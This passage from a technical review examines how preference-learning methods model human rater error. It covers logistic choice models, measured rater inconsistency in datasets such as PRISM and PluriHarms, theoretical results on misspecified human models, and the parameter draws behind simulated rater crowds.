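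People can also repeat the same mistake, which violates the assumption that errors are independent. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the reward is known, the logistic model still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats the four earlier choices as independent errors. The paper instead applies the exponential formula to whole policies, so a person's past choices change the prediction of their next one. In Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, this model predicted people's behaviour far more accurately than the logistic one. The evidence comes from actions rather than comparisons, but a rater who always favours the more confident-sounding answer has a similar habit.

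Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that one number per option is enough to represent what people value. A reward function ranks every pair of options, but a person may be unable to rank a frank answer against a kind one because their merits have no common scale. If the interface forces a choice, the person still gives a label, and the learner turns it into a difference in reward.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a more elaborate model of human error, built from a list of known biases, may leave out an important one. The biases could instead be learned from data along with the reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that even a preference for simpler explanations cannot separate a plausible account of a person from an implausible one that predicts the same behaviour. In the logistic formula, for example, reversing the sign of every reward and the sign of beta leaves all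 the probabilities unchanged, so the choices of someone who roughly maximises a reward are also the choices of someone who roughly minimises its opposite.

Defenders reply that a rough model of people can still be useful. Laidlaw and Dragan themselves keep the reward and the exponential form. They hold that people are generally close enough to optimal for a model like theirs to work, and that reward-based models need much less data than models that imitate people directly and tend to transfer more easily to new settings. Defenders also argue that statisticians already have suitable tools, since a logistic model can include a separate beta for each rater or extra terms for particular items. Ghafouri and colleagues call this the strongest version of the standard view and agree that such extensions exist. They object that the extended models still treat every response as a noisy measurement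 of some preference, even when the person had none.

The critics concede a good deal on simple tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on one scale, and Ghafouri and colleagues think that people probably do have stable preferences between answers of clearly different quality. They also accept the random-utility view of someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts because different legitimate considerations come to mind, and they consider training on such a weak preference defensible. Judging whether a walking robot stays upright fits these conditions well, but judging answers to questions about politics or morality often doesn't.

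### Measured error rates

To measure how often people err, an experimenter must have them label pairs whose true rewards are known. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) did this with video games to test T-REX, a method that learns from ranked demonstrations. For each game, the researchers took 12 recordings of an agent playing and formed all 132 ordered pairs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the two recordings side by side and marked one as better or said they were not sure. Each pair received six labels. The researchers kept the majority label and dropped pairs with no majority or a majority for "not sure".

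Chhan and colleagues cite this experiment for a human error range of 12% to 37%, which they use in designing their simulated crowds. The experiment scored majority labels on the pairs that survived the filter, so these figures can't be the error rates of individual raters. If all six workers erred independently at the same rate and nobody answered "not sure", a majority error of 12% would correspond to about 33% for each worker, and 37% to about 45%. If the same difficult pairs misled most workers, voting would remove fewer errors and the individual rates would be closer to the majority's.

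The researchers expected the labels to be a worst case, since some workers may have clicked at random to finish the task. T-REX still learned good policies for many of the games, but it failed on some, including the racing game Enduro, where the labels were too noisy.

### Error or a different criterion?

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, found much higher rates in two datasets from Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand. Human raters compared clips of the hand manipulating a pen, and their labels contradicted the environment's own reward on 60% of pairs in one dataset (pen-human) and 55% in the other (pen-cloned). Yang and colleagues call these contradictions noise.

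Independent random errors don't easily explain labels that contradict the reward more than 50% of the time, since neither logistic noise nor occasional flips would make the worse option the more likely choice. In a small sample, though, the rate could exceed 50% by chance, and datasets of this kind are small. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee et al., 2023) used 100 to 500 labels per task. With 100 labels, random guesses would contradict the reward on at least 60% of pairs about 3% of the time, and on at least 55% about 18% of the time. With 500 labels, they would practically never reach 60% and would reach 55% only about 1.4% of the time.

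At least some of the contradictions plausibly arise because raters judge clips by a different criterion from the reward. An and colleagues, who used the same two pen tasks, explain that the experimenters define a set of desirable behaviours and instruct the rater to label accordingly, so the rater never sees the reward. They also describe the Adroit reward as sparse, which means the hand earns it only at certain moments. A person may prefer a clip in which the hand is turning the pen the right way over a clumsier clip that contains more of the rewarded moments.

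At first, the performance of agents trained on these labels seems to support that explanation. An and colleagues' method, DPPO (not to be confused with DPO), trains a policy directly on the preferences. Its normalised score, based on the environment's reward, averaged 75.7 over the two pen datasets. CQL and IQL, two standard algorithms trained on the reward itself, averaged 43.3 and 52.6. A policy trained on labels that were mostly wrong about the reward seems unlikely to outscore policies trained on the reward itself.

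An agent can do well on the Adroit tasks without learning much from the labels. Adroit includes recordings of human demonstrations, and DPPO moves its policy closer to the clips that raters preferred. If both clips in a pair show competent behaviour, the agent benefits from imitating either one. Yang and colleagues' method also scored well on the pen tasks (70.2 and 89.0), but there they added a term that rewards copying the recorded behaviour. They attribute the limits on their results to label quality, after finding on a different robot that all the preference-based methods did worse as artificial noise approached 50%. That experiment shows how random noise affects a learner, but not whether the human labels were random.

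Two further checks could distinguish rater error from the use of a different criterion. If several people labeled the same pairs and mostly agreed with one another while contradicting the reward, they would be following some shared standard. Researchers could also train one agent on the original labels and another on randomly shuffled ones. If both performed equally well, the good scores would come from imitation rather than from the labels.

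Without further checks, labels that contradict the environment's reward 60% of the time could come from a rater who pursues a different reward or from one who pursues the environment's reward with a slightly negative beta. Only the second explanation treats the rater as irrational. A simulated rater that uses the environment's reward and flips 60% of labels would reproduce the overall rate but spread the contradictions evenly over all pairs, whereas a real rater with a different criterion would concentrate them on pairs where the two standards conflict.

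### Do people give the same answer twice?

Consistency is easier to measure than error because it doesn't require knowing the true reward. Ghafouri and colleagues measured it in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries talk to language models and score the answers on a scale up to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model's numerical representations of the text to find similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more.

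By this measure, the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. The share of raters with at least one inconsistency is less informative, because anyone who rates enough similar items will almost inevitably be inconsistent on at least one pair. With a wider pool of similar pairs, this share reached 99.4% in PRISM and 100% in PluriHarms.

Both medians probably overstate how often people change their minds. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent scores in 19.9% of PRISM pairs in their main analysis and 54.9% in a robustness check. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the main analysis, only 65 had the same prompt and the same answer. In the others the text differed somewhat, so a person with a perfectly stable reward might have scored the two items in a pair differently. In PluriHarms, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the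 other in four of the seven pairs they analyzed.

The three remaining PluriHarms pairs each contain two wordings of the same request and provide a cleaner test. In the 281 cases where one person rated both versions, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person rated a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor's safety system 100 for harmfulness in one wording and 0 in the other.

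Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone scored the same exchange twice, at least 15 points apart. They classified 57% as *non-attitudes*, meaning that the person had no real preference to report. For example, one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified another 32% as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. These percentages apply only to cases selected for inconsistency, and the categories depend on the researchers' judgement of what a reasonable person could prefer.

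These findings concern scores, and Christiano and colleagues found that people compare options more consistently than they score them. Someone's rating of an answer may shift by 20 points without changing whether they prefer it to another. A rater with a non-attitude chooses at random in a comparison, as a logistic rater does when two options have equal rewards. Random non-attitudes would therefore mostly waste labels. Answers that change with wording or presentation are more harmful, because the learner can mistake the wording for something people value.

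Some of the inconsistency in PluriHarms appeared to go with lower harm ratings. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters, those with the lower ratios, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. If the two halves differed only in how noisy their ratings were, their averages would be about equal.

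The ratio measures more than error, though. Someone who rates a mild question about privacy low and a dangerous one high has a high variance within the theme for good reason. Careless answers could also produce the difference between the two halves. Random answers on a scale from 0 to 100 average about 50, so they lower the average ratings of prompts that careful people rate near the top. Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the concern about carelessness by noting that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

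Removing raters with high ratios changed the majority's verdict of harmful or not harmful on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five, which are closer to the number of people who label an item in practice. They drew panels from all raters, from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, the majority changed on 17 prompts for the consistent half and on 11 for the inconsistent half. Panels of five vary by chance, and restricting them to inconsistent raters also changed verdicts, so removing unreliable people can explain only part of the effect. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

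Simulated crowds usually give each rater a fixed level of noise, but in PluriHarms, inconsistency depended more on the theme than on the rater. In a statistical model of the inconsistency ratios, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variance left unexplained by age, politics and other personal characteristics, while differences between raters accounted for about 11%. The personal characteristics predicted almost nothing, which rules out simple screening by demographic group.

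### Agreement between raters

Agreement rates between people can't separate error from differing rewards, so the 73% agreement on general instructions in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* could reflect either or both. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lets raters accept more than one answer, which removes the assumption that one option must be better. For this dataset, 20 people in Malaysia judged language-model answers to 107 prompts on locally contested subjects. Three people judged each prompt, marking each of its three answers as acceptable or not. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three people.

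Chua and colleagues conclude that picking a single winner hides answers that people support. The 79% figure is weaker evidence of a shared view than it appears, because participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each person accepted each answer at random with 65% probability, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more answers with majority support. The data do show that people often find several answers good enough. A forced comparison would record a win for one answer and a loss for another, even if both were acceptable.

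Accepting several answers is also compatible with having a stable reward, since a person may accept two answers and still prefer one. Chua and colleagues' participants did not compare answers directly, so their data provide little evidence of how often people would agree on the better one.

### Scripted and human raters

If people broke the models' assumptions in ways that affected all learning algorithms equally, a simulation could still rank the algorithms correctly. Evidence on this is limited, partly because few experiments run the same algorithms on both simulated and human labels.

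Yang and colleagues compared DPPO with LiRE, a method that learns a reward model from ranked lists of clips. With scripted raters, LiRE had the higher average score in three of four groups of control tasks. With human labels on the pen tasks, DPPO scored 76.3 and 75.1, while LiRE scored only 4.5 and 14.4. The change in raters may not explain this reversal, because the tasks also changed, and Yang and colleagues attribute LiRE's low scores to its reliance on repeated clips, which does not depend on who labels them. On a third dataset with human labels, in which a robot arm presses a button, LiRE again scored higher, 70.0 to 50.4.

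An and colleagues made a more direct comparison, testing DPPO and two versions of Preference Transformer, which learns a reward model from preferences and passes it to a standard algorithm, either IQL or CQL. They used both human labels and labels from a scripted rater, in this case an oracle. DPPO had the best average with both kinds of label. DPPO and the IQL version performed about as well with scripted labels as with human ones, but the CQL version did much worse with scripted labels.

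An and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat scripted and human preferences as interchangeable. Their CQL version did better with human labels than with scripted ones, as Christiano and colleagues had found with the Ant robot. Simply adding mistakes to an oracle's labels would not necessarily close such a gap. As in the earlier study, the human raters followed instructions about desirable behaviour, such as keeping a hopping robot balanced, and the CQL version may have learned better from that guidance than from the task's own reward. An experimenter with only the scripted labels would have underrated the CQL version.

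## What a learner infers when it assumes the wrong choice model

A learner infers rewards from labels using an assumed model of how rewards produce labels. If that model is wrong, the learner can misjudge how much better one option is than another, and sometimes which option is better, however many labels it receives. This can happen even with a single rater and a single learner.

### What errors reveal about the size of a gap

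An oracle reveals only the order of the options. If A, B and C are worth 10, 9 and 0, its labels are the same as if they were worth 10, 1 and 0. The difference matters because reinforcement learning maximises average reward. Suppose one policy always produces B, while another produces A half the time and C the other half. The first policy is better if B is worth 9 (an average of 9 against 5) and worse if B is worth 1 (1 against 5). More oracle labels on the three pairs would not show which policy is better.

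A logistic rater's mistakes reveal the size of the reward gap between two options. If it picks A over B 73% of the time, the odds are 2.7 to 1, and the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, divided by beta, or about 1 when beta is 1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states the general result that noiseless comparisons reveal only ordinal information about the reward, while comparisons with Boltzmann noise also reveal cardinal information.

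*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives a proof for an extreme case in which a person repeatedly chooses between two actions. A perfectly rational person makes the same choice under every candidate reward, so the learner finds out nothing about the reward, but a logistic person's choice frequencies identify it completely.

That proof assumes the learner knows the exact frequencies, which no data set contains. With beta = 1, it takes around 500 labels of the same pair to tell a gap of 1 from a gap of 1.2 with reasonable confidence. Wide gaps are harder to tell apart, because at a gap of 10 or 12 a logistic rater errs so rarely that it is practically an oracle in both cases.

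A simulated rater that flips its labels at a constant rate makes errors equally often whether the reward gap between two options is large or small. Repeated labels from this rater therefore show which option is better, though more slowly than an oracle's labels would, but not by how much.

In control tasks, the oracle's limitation is less severe because clips contain different mixtures of the same behaviours. If the oracle prefers a clip with two steps of standing to a clip with one step of running, and nothing else in the clips earns reward, a step of running earns less than two steps of standing. Many such comparisons narrow down the relative sizes of the rewards.

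### When the learner's model is right by construction

In many simulations, the learner assumes the same logistic model that generates the labels. B-Pref's Stoc rater is an example, and the raters in Chhan and colleagues' crowds differ from it mainly by occasionally flipping a label. With enough labels, the learner can recover the true reward gaps from the label frequencies, up to an arbitrary scale. The errors increase the number of labels it needs but don't bias what it infers, so these experiments are an easier test than human labels would be.

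Oracle labels do not match the logistic model either. A logistic rater has some chance of error at any finite reward gap, so the fit to an oracle's error-free labels keeps improving as the learned gaps grow. The final size of the gaps depends on when training stops and how smoothly the network generalises from one option to the next.

### Three options, 90% correct

For example, a rater might label every pair among three options, A, B and C in descending order of reward, correctly 90% of the time. No reward function reproduces these labels under a logistic choice model, because the odds multiply in that model, so 90% for A over B and for B over C implies 98.8% for A over C.

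The learner therefore compromises. If it has equally many labels of each pair, symmetry makes the two neighbouring gaps equal. Call each of them x, so that the gap between A and C is 2x. The best fit matches the number of comparisons each option wins. A wins 90% of its comparisons with B and 90% of those with C, so the two predicted probabilities must add up to 1.8:

1 / (1 + exp(−x)) + 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)) = 1.8

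The solution is x = 1.63. The fitted model predicts that the rater picks the better option 84% of the time for neighbouring pairs and 96% for A against C. It underestimates the rater's accuracy on the neighbouring pairs and overestimates it on A against C.

The learner also infers that B's reward is exactly halfway between A's and C's. It would infer this whether the true rewards were 10, 9 and 0 or 10, 1 and 0, because a constant flip rate doesn't depend on the spacing between rewards. It would therefore rate a policy that always produces B the same as one that produces A or C with equal probability, although always producing B is much better in the first case and much worse in the second.

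When a learner assumes the wrong choice model, the selection of pairs to label changes the answer it converges to, whereas under a correct model that selection affects only the precision of the estimates.

| Pairs labelled | Learned gap, A to B | Learned gap, B to C | Predicted accuracy: A–B, B–C, A–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 1.63 | 1.63 | 84%, 84%, 96% |
| A–B and B–C only | 2.20 | 2.20 | 90%, 90%, 98.8% |
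| All three, but A–C ten times as often | 1.18 | 1.18 | 76%, 76%, 91% |
| A–B and A–C only | 2.20 | 0 | 90%, 50%, 90% |

In the last row, A beats B and C equally often, so the learner decides that B and C are worth the same.

With four options, the learner can choose the wrong winner. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, and the rater labels only B against C, C against D, and A against D, again with 90% accuracy. The learner infers a gap of 2.2 from each label frequency. It places A and C level, 2.2 above D, because A beat D no more reliably than C did. It places B 4.4 above D and so ranks B best. Adding equally many labels of A against B would restore the correct order, but an algorithm that selects its own pairs may not select that one.

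A learner can avoid some of this by assuming that raters sometimes make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random, which caps the predicted accuracy at 95%. Fitted to equal numbers of labels on the three pairs, their model predicts about 89% for neighbours and 95% for A against C, closer to the truth than the plain logistic model's predictions. A learner that assumed the exact flip rate, epsilon = 0.1, would fit the labels best as the gaps grew without limit, whatever their relative sizes. It would recover the order and leave the spacing undetermined, which is the correct conclusion from such labels.

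### A precedent in experimental economics

Economists faced the same problem in the 1990s, when they used repeated choices between gambles to test expected utility theory, in which a person weights the value of each outcome by its probability. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, John Hey and Chris Orme (1994) fitted this theory and several rivals to the choices of 80 people, adding random noise to the difference in value between gambles. They concluded that expected utility plus noise described many of their subjects reasonably well. In *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden (1998) combined expected utility with three accounts of error: a constant rate of slips, noise in the value difference, and preferences that vary from one moment to the next.

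The assumed error model can determine whether an economist rejects expected utility. Suppose someone prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, and then chooses between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Both chances are a quarter of what they were, so under expected utility the gap in value also shrinks to a quarter. If the gap is 2 in the first problem and 0.5 in the second, then with logistic noise the person would pick the $3,000 option 88% and 62% of the time. With a constant rate of slips, the two percentages should be equal. An economist who saw 88% and 62% would keep expected utility under the logistic model and reject it under the constant-rate model. The results would count against expected utility under both models only if the second figure fell below 50%.

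### Simulated people with known biases

Around 2020, researchers began to test how much a wrong model of people worsens a learner's inferences. Most of their experiments use inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers a reward from a person's actions rather than from labels. A comparison is a simple case of this problem, with a single choice between two actions.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies a learner that is wrong about which options the person considered. If a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheap one, a learner that assumes they saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. The study simulated people choosing routes across four grid maps containing lava, and gave the learner a different set of possible routes from the one each person chose from. It sorted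 the mismatches into five classes, with 24 cases in each, and measured the reward lost compared with a learner that knew the true set.

The median loss was zero in every class, but the average loss differed widely between classes. When both sets contained the best route and the learner's set was larger than the person's, the learner did slightly better than one with the correct set, with an average loss of −0.04. When the learner's set was smaller, the average loss was 0.04. These averages are equal and opposite because the expected loss is provably zero if the person would pick the same route from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped.

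The worst class by far was the one in which only the learner's set contained the best route and each set contained routes missing from the other. Its average loss was 2.06 and its maximum was 24.7. The person's choice could then be the worst route in the learner's set, and the learner inferred that the person preferred long routes through lava.

Comparisons largely avoid this problem because the interface determines the set of options, either two clips or two answers. The problem could return if a rater judged without watching one of the clips.

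Chan and colleagues varied the simulated person's bias and the learner's model of that person separately. They built 20 small random environments, each with 64 candidate rewards, and simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, including logistic noise, short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion, and an illusion of control over chance events. The learner computed exact probabilities for the candidate rewards, so any loss of accuracy came from the behaviour or the learner's model, not from an approximate algorithm.

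When the learner knew the bias, every type of bias except loss aversion (seven of the eight) had at least one setting that led to better inference than perfectly rational behaviour. When the learner instead assumed logistic noise with beta = 10, inference became much worse. Assuming the wrong model worsened inference by far more than inference varied from one bias to another, and the learner sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed logistic noise.

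A simulated driving task shows why a bias can help a learner infer the reward. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars however much they value speed, so the learner cannot infer that value from the merge. A short-sighted driver swerves off the road to overtake if they care a lot about speed, and merges if they care less. With four possible rewards, the driver with the longest planning horizon gave the learner almost no information (0.004 of the 1.39 nats needed to identify the reward), while the most short-sighted driver gave 0.70.

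These results show what a learner could infer with the right choice model, and Chan and colleagues note that a learner still needs a precise model to benefit from a bias. The simulated people also had only one bias at a time. For preference learning, the more relevant finding is how much worse inference gets when the learner assumes logistic noise by default, since nearly all methods do.

### Fitting beta instead of assuming it

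A simpler remedy is to keep the logistic model and estimate beta. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) compared three learners on grid maps whose tiles had four colours, each with an unknown reward. The default learner assumed beta = 1. The fitted learner estimated beta from a short calibration, using the simulated person's five responses to each of four known rewards. The exact learner knew the true model of the person. Each learner then inferred a new reward from five responses.

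When the simulated person's choices followed the logistic model but were very noisy, the default learner, which assumes beta = 1, did much worse than the fitted and exact learners, and the fitted learner nearly matched the exact one. When the person was more reliable than beta = 1 implies, the default learner did only slightly worse. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring towards a low beta if it can't be measured.

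The higher the beta a learner assumes, meaning the less noisy it takes the rater to be, the more strongly a wrong label counts against the true reward. Suppose the true reward gap between two options is 2 and the rater picks the worse one. A learner that assumes beta = 1 gives this label a 12% chance under the true reward, so that reward remains plausible. A learner that assumes beta = 5 gives it a chance of about 1 in 22,000, which practically rules the true reward out.

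Ghosal and colleagues also argue that when a person never errs, the true reward is a best fit for every assumed beta. Their proof does not hold in general because they ignore the denominator of the choice formula, which also depends on the reward. For example, if red tiles are worth 0.8 and blue tiles 0.6, such a person prefers red, but a logistic learner fits that label better with a gap wider than 0.2. The experiments still support the recommendation, at least for these small tasks.

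Fitting beta also helped with some people whose choices were not logistic. With demonstrations from a person who was both short-sighted and overly influenced by the best moment of an experience, the default learner lost 37% of the achievable reward (measured above random behaviour), the fitted learner 11% and the exact learner 5%. The standard errors are about 10 percentage points, so the last two figures do not differ reliably. Fitting also improved inference from comparisons made by short-sighted people. It did not help with optimism, where no single beta described the person's behaviour across different rewards.

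In a study with seven people, calibration improved inference from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made no difference for comparisons, because people answered them almost perfectly. A default of beta = 1 may therefore be harmless when comparisons are easy but lead to worse inference when they are hard. The study was small, and the researchers told participants which colours to value, so they had a known reward to calibrate against. Experimenters have no such reward when people judge answers to open questions.

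Beta also affects which kind of feedback a learner should request. Simulated people conveyed more through comparisons than demonstrations at low beta, and less at high beta. Someone who errs often can take many uninformative actions in a demonstration, while a comparison limits them to two options the learner chose to be informative.

### Which mismatches a learner can tolerate

The experiments cover a few biases. Two groups have tried to establish more generally when a nearly correct model of a person leads to a nearly correct reward, and they reached different conclusions.

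Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one result of each kind. They measured the error in the human model by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They measured the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

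Hong and colleagues' negative theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions. For any assumed model, any data set and any tolerance, however small, there is a true human model within that tolerance of the assumed one for which the learner's squared error exceeds half the largest possible value. Every recorded action is the one the person was most likely to take, so the error doesn't depend on unlucky data. The proof greatly raises the probability that the person acts within very narrow ranges around the recorded actions. They consider such a person unrealistic, since someone who often steers at one precise angle should also often steer at angles close to it.

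Their positive theorem assumes that a single reward fits the data best and that the true and assumed models are both strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of those parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the models, so improving the model of the person lowers this bound in proportion to the reduction in divergence.

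The guarantee can be weak for comparisons. For a logistic comparison with one unknown gap and beta = 1, the curvature equals p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct label. At a gap of 5 it is only 0.0066, so if gaps can be that large, the bound is about 300 times the divergence. A rater who flips labels at a constant rate epsilon, such as B-Pref's Mistake rater, does not meet the theorem's condition. The probability of a wrong label levels off at epsilon as the gap grows, so its logarithm flattens instead of continuing to curve downwards.

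Hong and colleagues tested the positive result on grid maps and on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. In both, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also trained a policy to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander, then gradually moved the learner's model of the player from near-perfect play towards this policy. The inferred reward improved steadily as they did so. This is encouraging but limited, because the learner had to infer only one number (the position of the landing pad), and blending in the true behaviour is an unusually direct way to correct a model.

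In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) look for exact conditions, rather than bounds, for when a learner can assume the wrong choice model and still infer a suitable reward. They assume finitely many states and actions and unlimited data, so the learner observes the person's choice probabilities exactly. They call an assumed model robust to a true one if the inferred reward always has the same best policies as the true reward or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order.

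| What the learner assumes | Mismatches that preserve the best policies | Mismatches that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | The person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a different beta |
| Perfect rationality | None | None |

This result implies that a learner loses nothing by assuming the wrong beta, whereas Ghosal and colleagues found that it can lose a lot. The studies differ in what the learner can adjust. If rewards can take any scale, a learner that assumes ten times the true beta infers rewards a tenth as large, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Ghosal and colleagues fixed the overall size of the reward, so their learner could not rescale rewards to make up for the wrong beta. They also supplied only five responses, too few to average out mistakes.

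The tolerance in the table's middle column does not carry over to pairwise labels, because it requires an assumed model that can reproduce whatever the person does. A Boltzmann learner can reproduce any set of positive action probabilities by giving each action a suitable value. With pairwise labels, it must fit many pairs with a few rewards, and no rewards produce 90% accuracy on all three pairs of A, B and C. In the four-option example, the labels for every pair favour the better option 90% of the time, and the learner still picks the wrong option as best.

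Inference under either assumed model is not robust to a wrong discount factor. Rewards can include bonuses that cancel out, such as 1,000 points for entering a place and a charge of the same amount, adjusted for the discount, on leaving it. The learner cannot tell from the person's choices whether such bonuses are present. If the person's discount is 0.90 and the learner assumes 0.91, the bonus and charge no longer cancel exactly and leave 10 points per visit, which may exceed every real reward in the task.

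Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the yes-or-no criterion with a distance between rewards that runs from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1. They could not guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the error in the discount, and they describe rewards that far apart as nearly unrelated. The same holds for errors about how actions change the environment. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they restate both results and expect them to apply to most models of behaviour.

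They also show that arbitrarily small changes in observed behaviour can correspond to large changes in the inferred reward. With beta = 1, a rater picks A 50.25% of the time if its reward is 0.01 higher than the other option's, and 49.75% of the time if it is 0.01 lower. The two rewards rank the options in opposite orders but produce almost the same labels. The distance between rewards ignores how strongly the person cares, so it overstates the problem in this case. Someone that close to indifference loses little if the learner gets the order wrong.

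Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two rewards with tiny values can be close together yet rank policies in opposite orders. They also object that real data rarely single out one best-fitting reward. Hong and colleagues list both points as limitations. Their bound for short-sighted people grows in proportion to the error in the discount, but it applies only where one reward fits best and the curvature condition holds. These conditions exclude the cancelling bonuses behind the negative result.

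The worst cases depend on allowing every possible reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of rewards could remove these cases, as long as the set still includes the true reward. A reward model with a few interpretable features is closer to the conditions of the positive theorem, while a large neural network that scores every state separately is closer to the conditions of the negative theorems.

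## How a crowd of raters with different error rates is drawn

The experimenter has to choose how the raters in a simulated crowd differ. In the main crowds of Chhan and colleagues, all raters share one true reward and one choice rule, but each has its own beta, gamma and epsilon. A rater's error rate depends on those three numbers and on the pairs the rater sees, and the program has no separate setting for that rate.

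### The draw in Crowd-PrefRL

In the 2025 revision of their paper, Chhan and colleagues give each rater a random beta between 0.1 and 10, gamma between 0.98 and 1, and epsilon between 0 and 0.2. The raters label pairs as B-Pref's SimTeacher does, except that they can't call a tie or skip a pair. Chhan and colleagues draw 100 crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 raters. Every rater labels every pair, so a crowd of 15 supplies 15,000 labels if the learner uses its full budget of 1,000 pairs on the walking task.

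To measure error rates, Chhan and colleagues first train an agent on oracle labels and save the pairs of 50-step clips that come up in training. They then compare each rater's labels on these pairs with the true reward. A crowd's spread is the standard deviation of its raters' error rates. The researchers chose parameter ranges that put most error rates between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% they take as the human range, although the human figures describe majority labels rather than those of individual raters.

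The training runs use only two crowds of 15 raters. In one, the spectral meta-learner had beaten the majority vote by about 4 percentage points, and in the other the two methods had done about equally well. These crowds show how much the outcome can vary, but not how an average crowd would do.

With gamma at 1, the chance that a rater mislabels a pair is

error = epsilon + (1 − 2 × epsilon) × q, where q = 1 / (1 + exp(beta × gap))

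Here q is the error rate of the logistic step alone. At a reward gap of 1, a rater with beta = 0.1 and epsilon = 0.2 is wrong 48.5% of the time, and one with beta = 10 and epsilon = 0.05 is wrong 5% of the time. Both sets of values are within the paper's ranges.

Flips alone can't raise a rater's error rate above 20%. To reach 40%, even a rater with the largest epsilon needs a logistic error of one third, which requires beta × gap to be about 0.69. A rater with beta = 5 has that logistic error only on pairs with a gap of about 0.14. Reaching the target of 15% to 40% therefore depends on how close the pairs are as well as on the raters.

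Gamma matters less. At 0.98, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry 29% of the weight instead of 20%, and the highest possible total falls by about a third, which adds some noise in the logistic step. But short-sighted raters tend to mislabel the same pairs, so adding more of them would not correct those mistakes.

### The distribution that the paper leaves out

In both versions of their paper, Chhan and colleagues say only that they draw each rater's parameters at random within the ranges, so anyone who rebuilds the crowds has to guess the distribution. The revised version links to no code. B-Pref's public code, whose rater model they adapted, doesn't include the distribution either, because Lee and colleagues made beta a setting for a single rater.

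The guessed distribution matters most for beta, which varies by a factor of 100, from 0.1 to 10. A uniform draw puts 9% of raters below 1, while a log-uniform draw puts half of them there, because it makes values from 0.1 to 1 as likely as values from 1 to 10. The table shows how each draw affects a large crowd if every pair has the same gap, epsilon is uniform and gamma is 1.

| Gap on every pair | Uniform beta: average error | Uniform beta: spread | Log-uniform beta: average error | Log-uniform beta: spread |
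|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 6 points | 46% | 5 points |
| 1 | 15% | 10 points | 29% | 15 points |
| 5 | 11% | 7 points | 17% | 11 points |

At a gap of 1, the log-uniform crowd makes almost twice as many errors as the uniform crowd. More than a third of the log-uniform raters err over 40% of the time, while more than half of the uniform raters err less than 15% of the time. The spread is smaller at both ends of the table, because nearly everyone is guessing on very close pairs, and on wide pairs the raters differ mainly in how often they slip.

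A uniform draw fits the stated target better than a log-uniform draw. If every pair had a gap of 0.3, about two thirds of uniformly drawn raters would have error rates between 15% and 40%. With the log-uniform draw, that share never exceeds about half, whatever gap all the pairs share. This is only weak evidence, because real data sets mix wide and close pairs.

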